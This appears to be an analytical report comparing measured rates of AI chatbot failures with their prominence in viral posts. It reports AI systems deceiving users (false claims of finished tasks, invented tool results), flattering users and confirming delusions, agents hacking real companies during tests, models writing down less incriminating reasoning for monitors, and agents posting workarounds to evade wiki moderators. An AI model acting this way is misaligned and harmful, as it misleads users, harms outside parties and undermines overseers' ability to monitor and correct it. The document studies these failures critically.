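OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, says the company measures factual errors by collecting answers to prompts that represent real ChatGPT use. It then uses a language model with web access to check those answers for mistakes. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two versions of GPT-5 with two older models.

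| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Even for a single model, errors can seem more or less common depending on whether they are counted per claim or per answer. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, which means it made about one wrong claim for every three answers. Only one answer in 21 contained a major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with web access, OpenAI reported error rates below 1% in each of five subjects, including law, tax and news.

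Tests by outside organizations have found more problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

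Much of the gap between 45% and OpenAI's figures probably comes from different definitions of failure. A journalist would count a misleading citation as a failure even if the claim beside it is true. The broadcasters also chose the questions, so their test only shows how assistants handle news.

Many accurate answers in Google's AI Overviews were also poorly supported by the pages they cited, according to other outlets' reports of the 2026 New York Times analysis that rated 91% of the overviews accurate. Overall, serious factual errors turned up in roughly one in 20 to one in five answers, depending on the product, the subject and the year.

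Developers also test models on conversations that users have complained about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. On these, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Such a set is useful for comparing models on hard cases but, as OpenAI acknowledges, can't show how often they fail in general.

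### Deception in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI calls an answer deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily deceptive. To detect deception, an automated monitor compares what the user sees with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time in real use, significantly less than GPT-5.1 and slightly less than GPT-5. The company had run its monitors on large samples from a pre-release trial. It counted invented facts and citations, false accounts of what a search or other tool had returned, claims to be working in the background, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them.

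*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a newer study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, drew on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from 12 to 26 March 2026. The researchers had GPT-5 Thinking check the last reply in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also give corresponding figures for GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
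|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task that it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Uses the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
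| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

These rates add up to 0.95% for GPT-5.2 and 1.13% for GPT-5.4. The true share of affected replies is somewhat lower if some replies belong in two categories. So for GPT-5.2, OpenAI has published both 1.6% and a breakdown totaling at most 0.95%, using different samples and somewhat different categories. It seems safest to say "around 1%". OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations produces false alarms in the table's top category, though it raised this about its estimates for GPT-5.5.

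A rate of 1% is much higher than most people would guess from viral posts, which rarely show this kind of reply. These replies also fit the definition of acting against the user better than most famous screenshots do, if the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model was doing. But the typical case is a dull one in which a chatbot claims to have checked a source it didn't check, or to have finished a job it left half done, and the reply looks exactly like an honest one. Someone who sent the 2025 average of 26 messages a week, always to one of these models, would get about one such reply a month and probably not notice.

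Neither source measures how much harm the deception did, so an invented search result about a film counts the same as one about a drug dose.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rules on sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies, on harassment in 63.4 and on hate in 39.0. The user presumably asked for the text in many of these cases, and the harassment category includes abuse of anyone, not only the user. Unprovoked abuse of the user must therefore be rarer than 63.4 in 100,000 replies, but the figures don't show how much rarer.

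### Harm through agreement

A chatbot can also harm people by telling them what they want to hear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the conversations were with its chatbot, Claude.

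The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or given fabricated information. In one group of conversations, it used phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" with people who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods.

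Potential harm is not evidence of actual harm, and a transcript seldom shows what somebody came to believe. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for instance because they had acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had apparently acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later returned to say "it wasn't me". Both figures include conversations with only moderate potential for harm. They are probably minimums, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't usually return to say so.

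These averages combine subjects with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

In these conversations, Claude most often contributed to the distortion by flattering users and confirming what they already thought. Users most often sought out the distortion and built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. People are unlikely to complain publicly about answers they like, so public complaints are a particularly bad guide to this kind of harm.

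Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular model, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, which would be selection bias within the company's own records.

### Users in crisis and inadequate replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental-health crisis, along with test scores for the model's replies. People often confuse the estimates about users with the scores for the chatbot.

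| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Acceptable replies on hard tests, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies on hard tests, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

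The shares of users don't show that ChatGPT caused the crises or handled them badly. People had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who experience them. OpenAI filled the tests with conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the test scores don't mean that ChatGPT gives a bad answer to 8% or 9% of people in crisis.

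The post doesn't say how often people in crisis got an inadequate reply in real use. It says only that such replies had fallen by 65% to 80% since August, which could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another about which replies were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no single correct count.

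Williams and colleagues later measured bad replies as a share of all replies. In March 2026, 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 3.7 gave unsafe help with self-harm. Another 32.1 encouraged unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2.

These numbers can't be divided by the earlier ones to get a failure rate, because they come from different models, months and detectors. A reply can also encourage a paranoid belief in someone who shows no sign of an emergency. So the 10 messages in 100,000 that show signs of psychosis or mania and the 5.2 replies in 100,000 that reinforce such beliefs don't show that ChatGPT fails half the people in that state. Calculating that share would require both counts from the same conversations.

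### Agents

Most samples of chat leave out agents, which can do damage without saying anything alarming. The closest to a systematic sample of agent use is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI took recent sessions of its own employees using coding agents and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. Another model simulated the outside tools, so the agent couldn't break anything real. A monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

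Grade 3 misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and grade 4 misbehaviour never occurred. Milder misbehaviour was slightly more common in GPT-5.5, which more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on code changes, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. These behaviours closely resemble what people complained about on X.

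OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mentions 120,000 employee sessions in its account of this work. If the 0.01% comes from about that many sessions, it represents around 12 cases, and a true grade 4 rate of 1 in 40,000 could still produce none. OpenAI's engineers may also be better than most people at giving an agent clear instructions, so these low rates may not apply to other users.

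OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest comparison, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Measured rates and prominence in viral posts

Nobody has counted how often each kind of failure appears among viral posts, so most entries in the last column below are judgments. The only count comes from the X study of scheming, which used a different definition from OpenAI's.

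| Kind of failure | Measured rate | Who measured it, and on what | Prominence in viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant problem in an answer about news | 45% of answers | EBU and BBC, four assistants | Low, unless the mistake is absurd (judgment) |
| Major factual error | 4.8% of answers | OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Low, unless the mistake is absurd (judgment) |
| Deception about facts, tools or finished work | Around 1% of replies | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Low (judgment) |
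| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 76 per 100,000 conversations | Sharma and colleagues, Claude | Medium (judgment) |
| Abusive or threatening text, aimed at anyone | 63 per 100,000 replies | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | High when aimed at the user (judgment) |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 32 per 100,000 replies | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Medium (judgment) |
| Serious misbehaviour by a coding agent | 10 per 100,000 cases | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High: 698 incidents of any severity on X in five months (count) |
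| Reinforcing delusions | 5 per 100,000 replies | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | High, mostly through news stories (judgment) |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 4 per 100,000 replies | Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | High, mostly through news stories (judgment) |

If the judgments are roughly right, the more common a kind of failure is, the less prominent it tends to be. One would expect this if some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to be publicized. The public may still be right to worry about the prominent failures, because the rare ones near the bottom of the table include those that can kill people.

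The rows are not strictly comparable. Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations, and any one of the many replies in a conversation can earn it a severe rating. Anthropic's category also includes fabricated information. So although Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs about 15 times as often as Williams and colleagues found replies that reinforced delusions, the gap is weak evidence of whether Claude is worse than ChatGPT.

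### Low rates and large totals

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even that small share would be about 1.2 million people.

If GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe help with self-harm held for all of the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in June 2025, ChatGPT would have given about 96,000 such replies a day. The real number is uncertain, since much of that traffic went to other models and some users ask repeatedly. Even a tenth of that estimate would be about 9,600 replies a day, too many to call isolated cases.

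A small total can also hide a high rate. If a companion app has 10,000 conversations a day and fails dangerously in 1% of them, it causes 100 dangerous failures a day. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day would cause 10,000, even if it failed in only 1 in 100,000. A parent choosing between them should still prefer the larger chatbot, which is a thousand times safer per conversation. A government deciding where to send inspectors first might reasonably choose the larger chatbot too, because it causes more failures in total.

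### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI and Anthropic are evaluating their own chatbots, which is an obvious reason for doubt, but there are some signs of good faith. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before looking at the results, reported that the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed, and corrected an error that had made their method look better than it was. They also published the tripling of false statements about tools, a result a company would have little reason to invent. Still, companies decide which studies to publish, and OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't see the conversations. Outsiders can draw their own samples when the outputs are public, as with the images Grok generated on X, but they can't do this with private chats.

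The samples also leave out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, other companies' products built on the same models, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone in serious trouble might well choose a temporary chat, and a user who attaches a contract for the chatbot to summarize might have more to lose from an invented clause than the average user.

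Language models assigned most of the labels. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and rating a severe case as moderate counts as agreement, so this figure doesn't establish how accurate the count of severe cases is. Their first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

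For very rare failures, false alarms are as much of a problem in systematic samples as in the posts on X. OpenAI compares detecting mental-health emergencies to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector can also miss failures that its instructions don't mention. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from the instructions for its coding-agent monitor, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases in that category as serious.

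Another weakness of deception measurements is that they rely on models writing down incriminating reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down such reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. A future fall in measured deception could therefore mean either that models deceive users less or that monitors catch them less often.

Some failures are too rare for any of these samples to catch reliably. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues could promise to detect kinds of behaviour nobody had listed in advance only if they occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. Behaviour just below that threshold could occur more than 70,000 times in a day of 2.6 billion messages. An outburst that occurs once in 10 million conversations would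 probably not appear in their sample, and the first evidence of it might well be somebody's screenshot.

Independent researchers can use old conversations from the public WildChat dataset to estimate roughly how often a newer chatbot fails. OpenAI tested this approach by replaying 100,000 of them through its newer models and comparing the results with how those models behaved in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data. That is too imprecise to tell whether deception affects 1% or 2% of replies, but it would show that a company claiming 0.1% was wrong. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may work less well for other companies' chatbots, since all its conversations are with ChatGPT.

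## When public outcry was right, and which serious failures it missed

A systematic sample measures only the failures someone has decided to count. If a company hasn't thought to look for a fault, its figures can look good even when its users can plainly see that something is wrong. This is the best argument against discounting viral failures, and OpenAI's own account of what happened in April 2025 supports it.

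### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. CNN (2025) described a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT replied that this was "not 'wrong'" and only showed what the user valued. Another user said they had stopped taking medication and gone on a spiritual journey, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them. VentureBeat described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000.

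Users deliberately provoked several of these failures. The toaster story was obviously invented, and VentureBeat mentions that ChatGPT praised the clarity of a user who was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. But people do stop taking their medication and tell a chatbot about it, so the prompts resembled what someone might type in earnest.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and thanks everyone who had spoken up. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

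The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, where a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for it, had said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

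Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

So users' ratings contradicted their public complaints, and the complaints were right. This is possibly because people rate answers to their own questions, and many enjoy being praised. Someone reading a stranger's screenshot doesn't get that pleasure and can see how silly the praise is. This is a guess, but it fits Anthropic's later finding that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or choices.

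OpenAI withdrew the faulty version quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully released for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI says it was watching usage and internal signals as well as user feedback, so its posts don't show how much the public complaints contributed. They probably contributed something, since Fortune reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was discussing the problem on X before the old version was fully back. OpenAI never published a figure for how much more sycophantic the update had been.

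### Why a burst of reports is better than one screenshot

One flattering reply would have been weak evidence that the update had changed anything, just as one hostile outburst is weak evidence of how often outbursts happen. Many reports in a short time can be much stronger evidence. Suppose two unconnected users a day normally post an example of flattery, and an update might have made flattery ten times as common.

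If 20 unconnected users post examples in one day, and the posts are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rise is:

(e^(−20) × 20^20) / (e^(−2) × 2^20) = e^(−18) × 10^20 ≈ 1.5 trillion

That number greatly overstates the evidence, because posts about a chatbot are not independent. After the first few became famous, other users went looking for flattery and had an audience for what they found. If fame alone made people ten times as likely to post, it would explain the 20 examples just as well as a change in the model would.

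Timing helps to separate the two explanations. Over a single weekend the number of conversations hardly changes, and users' expectations don't have time to drift as they do over three years. That leaves imitation as the main rival explanation, and a careful reader can reduce its influence by looking at posts from before the story was famous. (The timing was less tidy than it could have been. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, so some of the flattery may have started earlier.)

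Reproduction by strangers helps even more. If ten people type a similar prompt and eight get absurd praise, they have a rough failure rate from a small sample, provided that the other two also report their results. Anyone with an account could try this during those four days, and CNN's Anna Stewart tested the sycophantic version herself.

### Grok's images

The outcry about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led outsiders to count its failures, which the complaints about GPT-4o never did. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users then asked Grok to undress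 women and children in photos.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported two separate estimates of the scale. For its own estimate, The New York Times used two AI models to find sexual images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and people checked a selection. The Times conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts contained such images, or about 1.8 million of the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days.

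The other estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) says that the group classified them with AI assistance and manual review. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

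| Kind of image | Number in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualized, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The sample is large enough that chance would shift the larger total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 cases, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if every label was correct.

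The estimate depends more on how the CCDH defined a sexualized image than on chance. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The group didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell which images were edits of real people, or whether those people had consented. MLex's headline, which calls all 3 million "deepfakes", therefore goes beyond the evidence. Vergnolle (2026) also goes beyond it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by stating that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualized images of children under the same broad definition.

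Other evidence partly fills the gap about consent. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters of them asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". These groups used different definitions and samples, but all found that such images made up a large part of Grok's output.

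The outcry was therefore right about the scale. But Grok usually did what its users asked rather than acting against them, and the victims were the people in the photos. They could often see what had happened because Grok replied in public. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote under a sexualized image of herself. If a user altered someone's photo in Grok's private app, that person would probably never find out.

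xAI was slower to respond than OpenAI. At first, press enquiries drew only the reply "legacy media lies", as Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

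### Features of a trustworthy signal

Reports about GPT-4o and Grok shared several features that a lone screenshot lacks. The alarm over AI agents plotting on Moltbook is a useful comparison because it had some of the same features.

| Feature | GPT-4o | Grok | Plotting on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many reports within days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known change in the product | Update of 24 and 25 April | Image-editing feature of 29 December | Launch of the site |
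| Strangers could reproduce it | Yes | Yes, and in public | Not in a way that ruled out human authors |
| Later count | None published | 41% and 65% of images | Only weak evidence from the timing of posts |

Shared timing and a new product are clearly not enough to show that an outcry is right, since Moltbook had both. Reproducing the failure provides most of the evidence. It is also quick, whereas the CCDH's count appeared on 22 January, more than a week after X had imposed its main restrictions.

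Frequent failures are more likely to show these features. An outburst that occurs once in 10 million conversations would fail the reproduction test even if the screenshot was real, and it would probably never produce a burst of reports. A reader who finds none of the features should stay undecided about such a case.

Grok also shows how much increased use can contribute to a burst. It posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and about 14 times as many in the nine days after. Conger and colleagues don't say what share of the earlier images was sexualized, but the rise in use must have caused some of the rise in victims.

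### Serious failures without a screenshot

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no user who could have posted a screenshot. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes what it found.

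Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude had entered the systems of real organizations without permission. Each time, its task was to find hidden information on a simulated network, and according to the prompt it had no internet access. A mistake by Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had given it access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted login details and reached a database belonging to a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic said this was the only case where a model continued after apparent evidence that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it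 concluded this wasn't part of the exercise.

The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the disclosure. None of the organizations had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, so they could not have posted about it earlier.

This is one of the few cases where the total number of runs reviewed is known. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the three incidents affected six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and raised its count of incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Dividing four by 481 million would give a much lower rate, but it would be misleading if, as seems likely, the model had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts.

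A log review can also miss failures. Anthropic searched for one kind of failure, which OpenAI's disclosure had just made famous, and decided what to publish. Anthropic says it has since agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. An outside tester found another incident. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

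Outsiders also uncovered a case that OpenAI had kept quiet, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers during a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the pages in June, and that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. Researchers connected the agents to OpenAI partly through account names such as OpenAIResearcher. The activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site.

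The public learned of this only in September, about three months after the moderators' first deletions. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, after Reuters had published the story, although its officials had known for weeks, according to Satter. The moderators had seen the strange pages, but this was evidently not enough to reveal who was behind them or start a public outcry.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

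These incidents provide little direct evidence of how chatbots treat their users, because most involved agents under test and the people harmed were outsiders. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that its released products have, and mostly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic blamed the test arrangements more than the model's goals, calling the incidents more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7. The behaviour of the agents on the wiki is harder to excuse, because they tried to get round the people deleting their messages.

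What the incidents do establish is that a search for users' complaints, like the study of posts on X, can miss serious misbehaviour completely.

### What outcry does to developers

Defenders of public outcry can point to several faults that companies fixed. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. xAI dismissed the first reports about Grok but later restricted it. Publicity can also lead a company to check whether it has made the same mistake as a rival. Without OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have discovered what Claude did in April.

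Outcry can lead investigators to unrelated faults too. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting the company. By 14 October, it had not reached a conclusion about illegal images. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator had found a separate problem that let accounts without a verified age see restricted pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

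The opposing argument is that outcry makes companies fix what embarrasses them, which may not be what does the most harm. Grok is good evidence for this, because Conger and colleagues found that the January restrictions covered its public account but not its app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The company had dealt first with the part that everyone could see. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, so public anger at one chatbot left other sources of the same images in place.

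Public attention can also fade before regulators finish their work. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok, although she argues that the law required it. In December 2026 the European Commission's investigation was still unresolved, while a new ban on AI tools that digitally undress people was taking effect. She questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. The new ban may prove useful, but it also gives politicians a response to show an angry public.

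The evidence on GPT-4o is mixed. Altman publicly called the fault "annoying", which makes it sound minor, but in its second post OpenAI treated it as a risk to people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice. Fixing the well-known version of a fault also doesn't prevent related ones. OpenAI's later figures show that replies encouraging unhealthy dependence became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

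It is much harder to show that outcry takes effort away from more dangerous faults, because outsiders can't see how companies divide their staff's time. The worry is plausible for a company with few people to spare. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and a team that small could hardly do much else during a worldwide scandal. A fair test would compare how long a company took to fix faults that went viral with how long it took to fix similarly severe faults found only in its logs. Companies would have to release the dates when they first learned of the faults, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update.
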